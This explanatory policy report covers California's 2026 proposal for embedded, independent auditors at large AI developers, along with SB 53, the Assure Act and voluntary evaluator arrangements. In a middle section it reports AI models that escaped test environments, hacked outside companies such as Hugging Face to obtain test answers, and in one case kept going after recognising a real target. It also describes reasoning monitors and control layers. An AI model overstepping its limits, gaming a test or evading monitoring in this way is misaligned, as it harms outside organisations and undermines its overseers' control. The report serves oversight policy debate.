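# California's 2026 proposal for independent oversight and embedded auditors at large AI developers

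## How AI companies' safety was checked before the proposal

On November 18, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that the state require independent, ongoing oversight of the largest AI developers, including auditors who work inside the companies. The recommendations are not law. They would reverse the present arrangement, in which companies set their own baseline safety standards. The state, "not companies themselves," should set those standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

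The dispute concerns a handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is considered large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), apply only to large frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

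Each company has a safety framework, a published document saying how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The company usually names a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, decides what test result would show that a model has it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches that result. The company also runs the test, interprets the result and judges whether it has kept its commitments. OpenAI, for example, takes serious incidents to its own Safety Advisory Group and Safety and Security Committee under its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Companies can police themselves well or badly, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which they are doing.

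Outside organizations, called evaluators, have also tested models or their safeguards, mostly at the developer's invitation. They include METR, an independent research group; Irregular, a security company; and the British government's AI Security Institute. Typically, the developer gives the evaluator remote access to the model some weeks before a release. The evaluator tests the model on a set of tasks, such as simulated break-ins, and sends back the results. The developer then decides whether to change anything and describes the testing in the document that accompanies the release. Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), credits such partners with test environments "more diverse than we could build alone" and with an independent view of its models. These are real benefits, but the developer picks the evaluator, the version of the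 model and the dates. Evaluators working remotely also see only how a model behaves in a test, and very little of what the company does with its models the rest of the year.

An auditor has a different job, although many writers use the two words interchangeably. Auditors check a company against a standard, such as whether it ran the tests it promised in its framework and held back a release when a result called for it. In the summer of 2026, California's frontier law did not require developers to hire an auditor, although the legislature had twice come close to requiring one.

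### Two attempts to require an audit

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047, much the stricter of the two, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its requirements in a July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Before training a frontier model, a developer would have needed a full safety protocol and a working way to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to a third-party audit. The bill would also have banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the independent audits would have been yearly from January 2026, and the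 Attorney General could have obtained the auditor's unredacted report.

Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed in his message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He meant that nobody had good evidence of where the technology was heading, and he did not want to fix rules in law without it. This is an objection to regulating early, and it does not count especially against audits, which are one way a government might get that evidence.

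Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the missing analysis. In its March 2025 draft, the group suggested that an independent outside party evaluate advanced models, CalMatters reported. The group also asked lawmakers to consider protecting whistleblowers and whether the government needed a way to find out when a private company had developed a dangerous capability. The Governor of California (2025) released the final version, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on June 17.

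The phrase "trust but verify" caught on. In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) trace it to the California report and explain the reasoning. Governments face an evidence dilemma because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check those disclosures. The disclosures then inform later laws.

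The question of how much the state would verify was left to Wiener's second bill, SB 53. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed amending it to require a yearly third-party audit, citing the working group's recommendation of outside assessment. The audit would have checked only whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol, so a developer with a weak protocol could have passed. Audits would not have begun until 2030, because the committee thought the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow. By September the requirement had been deleted. The committee's later analysis lists the deletion first among a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns," and several of the others affected what outsiders would be able to learn.

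| | Earlier drafts of SB 53 (2025) | SB 53 as it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030, against the developer's own protocol | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Outside testing before release | Disclosure of the access given, the tester's independence and any limits on what the tester could say | Disclosure of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
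| Loss of control that counts as a critical incident | Causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The governor signed it on September 29 (Governor of California, 2025).

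### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 made the safety framework compulsory for large frontier developers. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

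A developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses third parties to assess risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks of using its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. The developer must comply with what it has written, but the law does not specify how good these practices must be. The Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

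The law requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it changes the document materially, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

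The Attorney General enforces all of this through civil penalties of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class.

Under SB 53, the state relies largely on what developers report about themselves. It receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk, but the developer writes the summaries and decides in the first instance whether an incident has occurred. The Attorney General can sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The most independent source of information is employees who work on these risks and believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law. SB 53 protects them from retaliation for going to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates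 on what became of a complaint. These employees may know a great deal, but whistleblowing works when something has already gone wrong and someone has chosen to risk their career, so it can't replace a person whose ordinary job is to check.

The public sees less than the state does. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymized report on incidents each year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

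A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defended it as a critical first step and noted that New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks, but wrote that California still needed a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. By then Newsom had signed two more bills meant to help build one: SB 813, on independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors.

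### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, before it knew the source. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its investigators connected the two events the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21. A week later, it added that the pre-release model involved was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release.

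OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. It reported that the intruding models had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but had not affected its customers' data. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot." The protections used in its commercial products had been switched off because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI later found that running the models with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The company already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the version running by August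 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

There had been earlier signs as well. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw some of the same unauthorized behavior, including forbidden internet access. When a related security problem came up in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not grasp the extent of what had been going on, and testing resumed. This was a failure of escalation, the passing of a serious finding to someone with the authority to act on it, and no test of the model could have caught it. (METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, investigated the models' behavior from outside.)

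OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Three organizations were affected, and the earliest run dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had not noticed at the time, and neither had the two affected organizations that Anthropic first managed to contact. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data.

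Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational problems. It and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment was connected to the internet. The models had been told it was not, so they mistook real companies for parts of the exercise. This explains most of what happened, but the oldest of the three models worked out that its target was real and continued anyway. The newest stopped on its own once the evidence was clear. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. In a follow-up that September, Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulation of one of the incidents. They took harmful actions substantially less often, but still "at concerning rates."

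On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company during testing, the third such case within weeks, as CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* noted. In a statement that Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) carried from Reuters, Meta likened the event to those "previously reported" at other companies. The model had internet access because of a mistake by Meta's evaluation partner, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026).

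Pre-release testing did not prevent these incidents, mostly because it examines what the public could do with a model, or what the model might do to the public, after release. The harm here occurred earlier, during testing itself. OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's newest model were research models with no planned release, so no pre-release evaluation was due. Testing a finished product with its safeguards on would also have revealed little about the same company's laboratory, where the safeguards were off, even if the product had passed. Nor does third-party testing of a model ensure that anyone independent is watching how the testing is done. Outside evaluators were already involved at Anthropic and Meta, and the faults lay partly in the environments those evaluators had built or run.

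SB 53 does not clearly cover these events either. It requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use, so a prototype that stays in the laboratory doesn't require one. The provisions on internal use are more relevant, but they require only periodic summaries of assessments the company has made. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic described involved intrusions and stolen credentials, but no deaths or injuries. The earlier draft of SB 53 would have counted a loss of control that damaged property as a reportable incident. The final law has one category that might apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the OpenAI incident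 qualifies, and the Anthropic incidents seem less likely to, since those models mostly believed they were following instructions. The public learned of all three companies' incidents because the companies chose to publish them. Anthropic's would probably have remained undisclosed if OpenAI's had not become public first.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Within days, OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again, and the company paused training for a second time. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

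## What California proposed and why its supporters want it required by law

The November recommendations grew out of an order Newsom issued in September. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported on September 18 that the order was a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents. Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and told agencies to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, two auditing laws he had signed that month. He also asked the group how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

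Newsom gave his reasons in the recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Individuals had apparently tried to use AI products to create bioweapons. AI agents had worked, alone or together, to defeat their companies' security protocols. Congress had not acted, and California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, so a state rule would reach much of the industry.

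This was a considerable change from 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected partly that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. The incidents of the summer weakened that objection, because the models that broke into outside companies were all being tested at the time. A rule based on where a model was deployed would have missed them.

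The recommendations came from the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's own administration, including its technology department. It isn't a safety regulator, although AB 1405 gives it the job of building the registry of AI auditors. It consulted four outside advisers and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Newsom named the advisers on September 23 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026), so they had eight weeks to advise the agency.

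Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first Chief Digital Officer. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and on new legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, of Stanford University, studies the governance of frontier science and advised the United States AI Safety Institute. The governor's office listed no current post for any of them at a company that auditors would enter.

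### What the recommendations would require

Under the proposal, according to the Governor of California, every AI company would have to meet minimum standards written by the state. Independent outsiders would also test and verify the companies' safety at "all stages," from training and development through to deployment.

The baseline standards would apply to every AI developer. The governor's announcement set no minimum size, so read literally, the standards would cover a three-person startup as well as Google. The burden on small companies would depend on what the standards require. Reporting serious incidents would take a small company little effort, but running elaborate tests for weapons knowledge could be a heavy burden and make little sense if its product only sorts invoices.

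The recommendations call for embedded auditors at large frontier developers, which SB 53 defines by revenue. They would also let a company qualify through significant spending on AI research and development, whatever its revenue, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing of frontier AI and one of the supporters quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

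The change matters because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and spend the money on training before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions before it had a product. A revenue test exempts such a company from the heavier duties even if its models are among the most dangerous in the world. Spending is a better guide to the risks that arose in the summer of 2026, because they came from research rather than sales.

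"Ongoing" means that oversight continues throughout the year, not only when a model is released. "Embedded" means that the auditor works inside the company. The fullest account of the idea is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI, an AI governance research organization, published three days after Newsom's order. Under its proposal, independent evaluators would have access like an employee's to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, beginning with three subjects: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. A California law could adopt weaker or stronger terms than GovAI's.

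The reference to "all stages" makes the largest practical difference. During training, an auditor could check whether the company measures a model's dangerous abilities as they grow and protects the model from theft. Development includes testing unfinished models and letting the company's own researchers use them, and all of the summer's break-ins happened during this stage. After deployment, an auditor could check whether the safeguards the company described are switched on and whether its incident reports match its logs. SB 53's transparency report, by contrast, is due only at deployment.

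AVERI wants the new auditors to watch first for steps toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. Outsiders with remote access to a model are least able to assess this, because a company whose models do a tenth of its research may release products much like those of a company whose models do nearly all of it. The difference would appear in internal records, such as those showing who wrote the code, who chose the experiments and how much computing power the models' own projects used.

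The recommendations also call for the state to write minimum safety and security standards and for independent organizations to verify that companies meet them. AVERI specifically praised this combination. The audit that lawmakers dropped from SB 53 had no such standard. If the state required every developer to monitor a model during hacking tests, with someone on duty who could stop the test, an auditor could check the test logs and duty roster and report whether the company had complied. An auditor working from a company's own protocol would have nothing to report about monitoring if the protocol did not mention it.

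The scheme therefore depends on standards that nobody has yet written. A vague standard, such as a duty to take "reasonable" precautions, will leave auditors to decide what counts as reasonable or accept the company's view, while a precise one may be out of date within months. Newsom's 2024 veto message raised a version of this problem. Better auditors do not solve it, although people inside the companies could tell the state when a standard no longer fits the work.

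Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, noticed another gap in the recommendations, which explicitly leave the legislature to decide who selects the auditors and who pays them. Bullock, who called the report otherwise excellent, thought this an encouraging sign. The agency had eight weeks, so leaving these choices to elected lawmakers was sensible. But an auditor whom the company picks and can replace is a very different check from one whom the state assigns, and the recommendations allow either.

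The oversight proposal came with proposals for wider incident reporting, verified shutdown protocols, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement.

### What a yearly audit or a test before release would miss

Other governments have already asked for outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for an annual audit, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for external evaluations. Either would be less intrusive than embedded auditors, so supporters of the California plan need to show that the extra intrusion has added benefits.

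An annual audit is modeled on the audit of company accounts. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors, who would check a developer's safety protocols and legal compliance, to accounting firms that check a company's finances. A yearly check suits matters that change slowly, such as whether a company reviewed its safety framework, kept its whistleblower channel open and sent its reports to the state on time. The results are also easy to compare from year to year.

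The OpenAI incident developed too quickly for such a schedule. Seven to eight weeks passed between the first signs inside the company, in late May, and the alarm on July 19. An auditor who made one short visit a year, on a date unrelated to events, would have had about a one in seven chance of arriving in that period. An auditor who came the following winter could have read the full sequence of events in the records and might have drawn useful lessons from it, but the intrusion at Hugging Face would already have happened.

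Another difficulty is that a compliance audit checks whether a company broke a rule, and OpenAI may not have broken one when it ran the tests without its commercial safeguards and without monitoring the models' written reasoning. Unless a rule required these protections during testing, an auditor could have given the company a clean report in June. Someone with a wider brief might have asked why OpenAI monitored its most dangerous tests the least.

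An embedded auditor could have missed all this too. The auditor would have needed to hear about the first signs in May, and even OpenAI's own leaders had not grasped the extent of the problem by early July. But an independent auditor working there continuously would have had several weeks in which they could have heard about the behavior and pressed the matter before testing resumed. That is an advantage over a yearly visit, but it depends on whom the auditor talks to and whether the company has to respond.

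The European code has a different weakness. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties on the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for severe risks as part of the full assessment before it goes on the European market. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, and for a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

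The European evaluations test the model itself, so in that respect they go deeper than an audit of paperwork. But they are required only for models headed to market, and OpenAI's research prototype was never going to be released. An evaluator who tests the finished model also may not learn how the company ran its own tests six months earlier. The Illinois audits of the company take place at long intervals, and the European evaluation is a close examination of a model at one point in its life. The California recommendations are meant to cover what happens between these checks.

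### The supporters' case for a mandate

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra stated the main argument: "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety." The companies have a conflict of interest because a developer that concludes its model is too dangerous has to delay a release, pay for more safeguards or stop a line of research while its competitors continue. The people who make that judgment are usually also responsible for the schedule and the revenue.

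Newsom likened the present arrangement to letting the fox guard the henhouse. Nelson, quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), accused the large technology companies of "a cavalier attitude toward risk." The argument for independent oversight holds even if the companies are honest, because honest people miss things in their own work. Scientists have reviewers and companies have outside accountants for the same reason. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about the summer suggest misunderstanding and haste more than concealment.

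Reich joked that there is more oversight of the cafeteria that sells sandwiches to a frontier developer's employees than of the AI models they design. This is slightly unfair to SB 53, which does impose requirements on AI models. But SB 53 doesn't send anyone into a developer's building to inspect it, whereas a county health inspector can enter the cafeteria unannounced and close it.

A cafeteria inspector is a government official who enforces a public code, and the cafeteria does not hire its own inspector. Reich's example therefore supports government inspectors at least as much as the private auditors in the California plan. It still supports a mandate, since hardly anyone would accept kitchen inspections that required the cook's consent.

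By the time the recommendations appeared, the companies had already promised some of the measures in them. In September the leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. In early December the White House announced that AI laboratories would hire external safety auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Most of those involved now accept outside evaluators and auditors, so the practical dispute has narrowed to whether a company should be free to remove them.

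Supporters want a legal requirement because a company that invites an auditor in voluntarily can later withdraw the invitation. It can also narrow the auditor's work by leaving out a research group, delaying a document or letting a contract lapse after an unwelcome report. It can do any of this without a public announcement, and a company under commercial pressure would have plausible reasons each time. A legal duty would prevent companies from opting out and give auditors somewhere to complain about delays.

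A law would also cover companies that never volunteered. The developers most willing to admit auditors are probably not the ones that most need them, and a company that admits them on its own takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. If every large developer has to meet the same requirement, being careful puts a company at less of a disadvantage. I expect this to matter more as competition intensifies, which is also when companies are most likely to weaken their voluntary promises.

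The danger that companies will withdraw their commitments is still a prediction. They made them only in September, and several have strong reasons to keep them, including the hope of avoiding harsher rules. A legal mandate would not guarantee good access either. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, welcomed the commitments, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. All of these problems could occur under a statute. For example, a law that required a company to host an auditor but did not define what the auditor may see would let the company decide.

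Supporters also cite public trust. Becerra said that people would trust the technology only through "verification, not pinky promises," and Reich hoped that governing it would build public trust and support responsible innovation. Even a rigorous voluntary audit has trouble building that trust, because the public cannot tell what the company asked the auditor to leave out. If the law set publicly known terms for audits, a favorable report would be more valuable, including to the audited company.

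Several of these endorsements come from interested parties. The governor's office collected the endorsements and did not collect objections. AVERI exists to make auditing universal. Andrew Freedman works for Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for independent verification organizations. He called the recommendations a full-throated endorsement of such organizations and publicly congratulated Hadfield on the recommendations. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the plan would work, though Freedman did expect disputes over logistics, timing, costs and the powers of state and federal government.

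Support from a company that would have to admit the auditors is more telling, and OpenAI has given California limited support. Xinhua reported that OpenAI backed SB 813 and AB 1405 while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments. None of this amounts to endorsing a California mandate for auditors inside the company, but it suggests that there is less disagreement over whether rules should be compulsory than over which government should write them. Newsom also asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum for national rules.

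### From recommendations to the Assure Act

AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use powers he already had rather than wait for the ordinary legislative calendar, which is slow compared with the pace of the summer's events. Under California's constitution, an ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. A law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends.

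Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also urged quick action. He summarized the recommendations as mandatory embedded evaluators, mandatory minimum standards, and state authority to issue emergency orders and require corrective action. The power to require corrective action could apply well short of an emergency. An auditor's finding is more useful if the state can order the company to fix the problem than if the only remedies are a fine afterward and a complete shutdown.

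Newsom leaves office in January, so the recommendations depend on his successor. Xavier Becerra called them a starting point and promised to move quickly with the legislature on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority. He reserved the right to adjust the plan where the evidence called for it. His campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* promises a process that includes industry input "but is not captured by it," with firm guardrails around harms, including AI operating beyond human oversight. These statements do not commit him to auditors who work inside the companies, because "independent verification" could also mean a yearly audit.

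Lawmakers made a more specific proposal on December 7, when they introduced the Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026). The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. Both changes follow the recommendations closely and would help close a gap, exposed over the summer, in how SB 53 treats laboratory prototypes.

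The bill appears to differ from the governor's summary on emergency powers. Newsom's office described a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The Assure Act would let state officials stop the training of models in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Stopping a training run means acting on an unfinished model, perhaps before anyone can demonstrate what it will do. Officials would need very good information from inside the company to use this power sensibly, and the auditors are the obvious people to supply it.

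The auditors were one part of a larger legislative push. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package introduced the same day that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium goes further than the recommendations, which would let the state impose a cap at a time of its choosing. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, joined a state senator in presenting a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits," according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

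The new legislative session began on December 7. California's legislature generally cannot hear or vote on a bill until 30 days after it is introduced, so the Assure Act's first hearing is unlikely before January, when Becerra takes office.

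## The case for auditors whom companies invite voluntarily

The main attraction of voluntary arrangements is that they can start sooner than a law. Even if the Assure Act passes in 2027, it may not take effect until 2028, whereas Anthropic already has outside evaluators working in its offices at its own invitation. Many supporters of voluntary arrangements would accept a law eventually, but they want embedded oversight to begin now, by agreement, while people are still learning how to do it.

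### What the executives promised

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

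Amodei's first remedy was for every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He considered this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Without it, a company could announce a slower pace and carry on as before, and outsiders who saw only its released models might take a long time to notice.

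Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. It promised them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the evaluators would work there permanently and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

Other executives promised less than Amodei. GovAI noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, but it credited only Amodei with promising an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the approach, which does not oblige either company to give evaluators access.

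### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues on that team. It also reported that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work.

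Anthropic also named the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

METR published its first assessment under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. It concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the trend that worried Amodei most. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR was free to tell readers so.

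OpenAI has been slower. Altman praised Amodei's proposal, but by mid-October OpenAI had published no plan for bringing evaluators in, according to IT之家. METR and Redwood Research had, however, already spent six days in its offices investigating the Hugging Face incident.

Voluntary access to unreleased models began before any of these promises. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. No law required these four competitors to do so. The pilot is good evidence that companies will cooperate with an outsider they trust, at least for a month and on a subject they have agreed to.

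### The White House accord

On September 29, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with six executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The December commitments list SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella has spoken favorably of embedded evaluators.

Under the accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. First, controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should also stop it from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses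 the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

Only one of the four layers involves an outsider. Mascellino reports that this auditor or evaluator must be independent and must assess whether the controls work, but mentions no minimum access, length of stay or right to publish. METR's team at Anthropic would meet this description, but it seems that a consulting firm that spent two weeks reading some documents in another city would too. The accord's standard is therefore much less demanding than what Amodei promised, and less demanding than what California's recommendations would require.

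It is also unclear who would judge the auditor's competence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if companies had to hire accredited auditors.

The fourth layer could make a real difference because, under the accord, an outsider's findings should reach directors who have a duty to follow up, rather than stopping with the staff who are trying to release the model. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor who reported to the board could have passed such warnings to directors, provided the auditor had heard about them.

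Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing," but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a signatory, called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to," according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei, who also signed, called it a start too. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

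The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

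The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. They could use that month to learn how the company works and even to criticize its draft standards. But they will be judging the company against its own standards, which was also the weakness of the audit that California lawmakers dropped from SB 53.

### Why start by agreement

The best argument for voluntary auditors is speed. Anthropic had evaluators in its offices 33 days after its public promise, and METR published its report three weeks later. If a California law passes in 2027 and takes effect on the usual date, it will start almost 16 months after Amodei's promise. His window of 6 to 12 months would have ended in September 2027. He may well be wrong about the danger, but if he is even roughly right, the most important period for oversight will be over before an ordinary statute can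 take effect.

Amodei had made the general point that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and he expected AI to change beyond recognition in that time.

This is a strong reason for companies to admit evaluators now, but it doesn't justify delaying legislation. Voluntary access can begin while a bill moves through committee, and lawmakers can learn from it. The argument would count against a mandate only if the prospect of one made companies less willing to start giving access, and there is little sign of that. The companies set their December deadlines two weeks after California published its recommendations.

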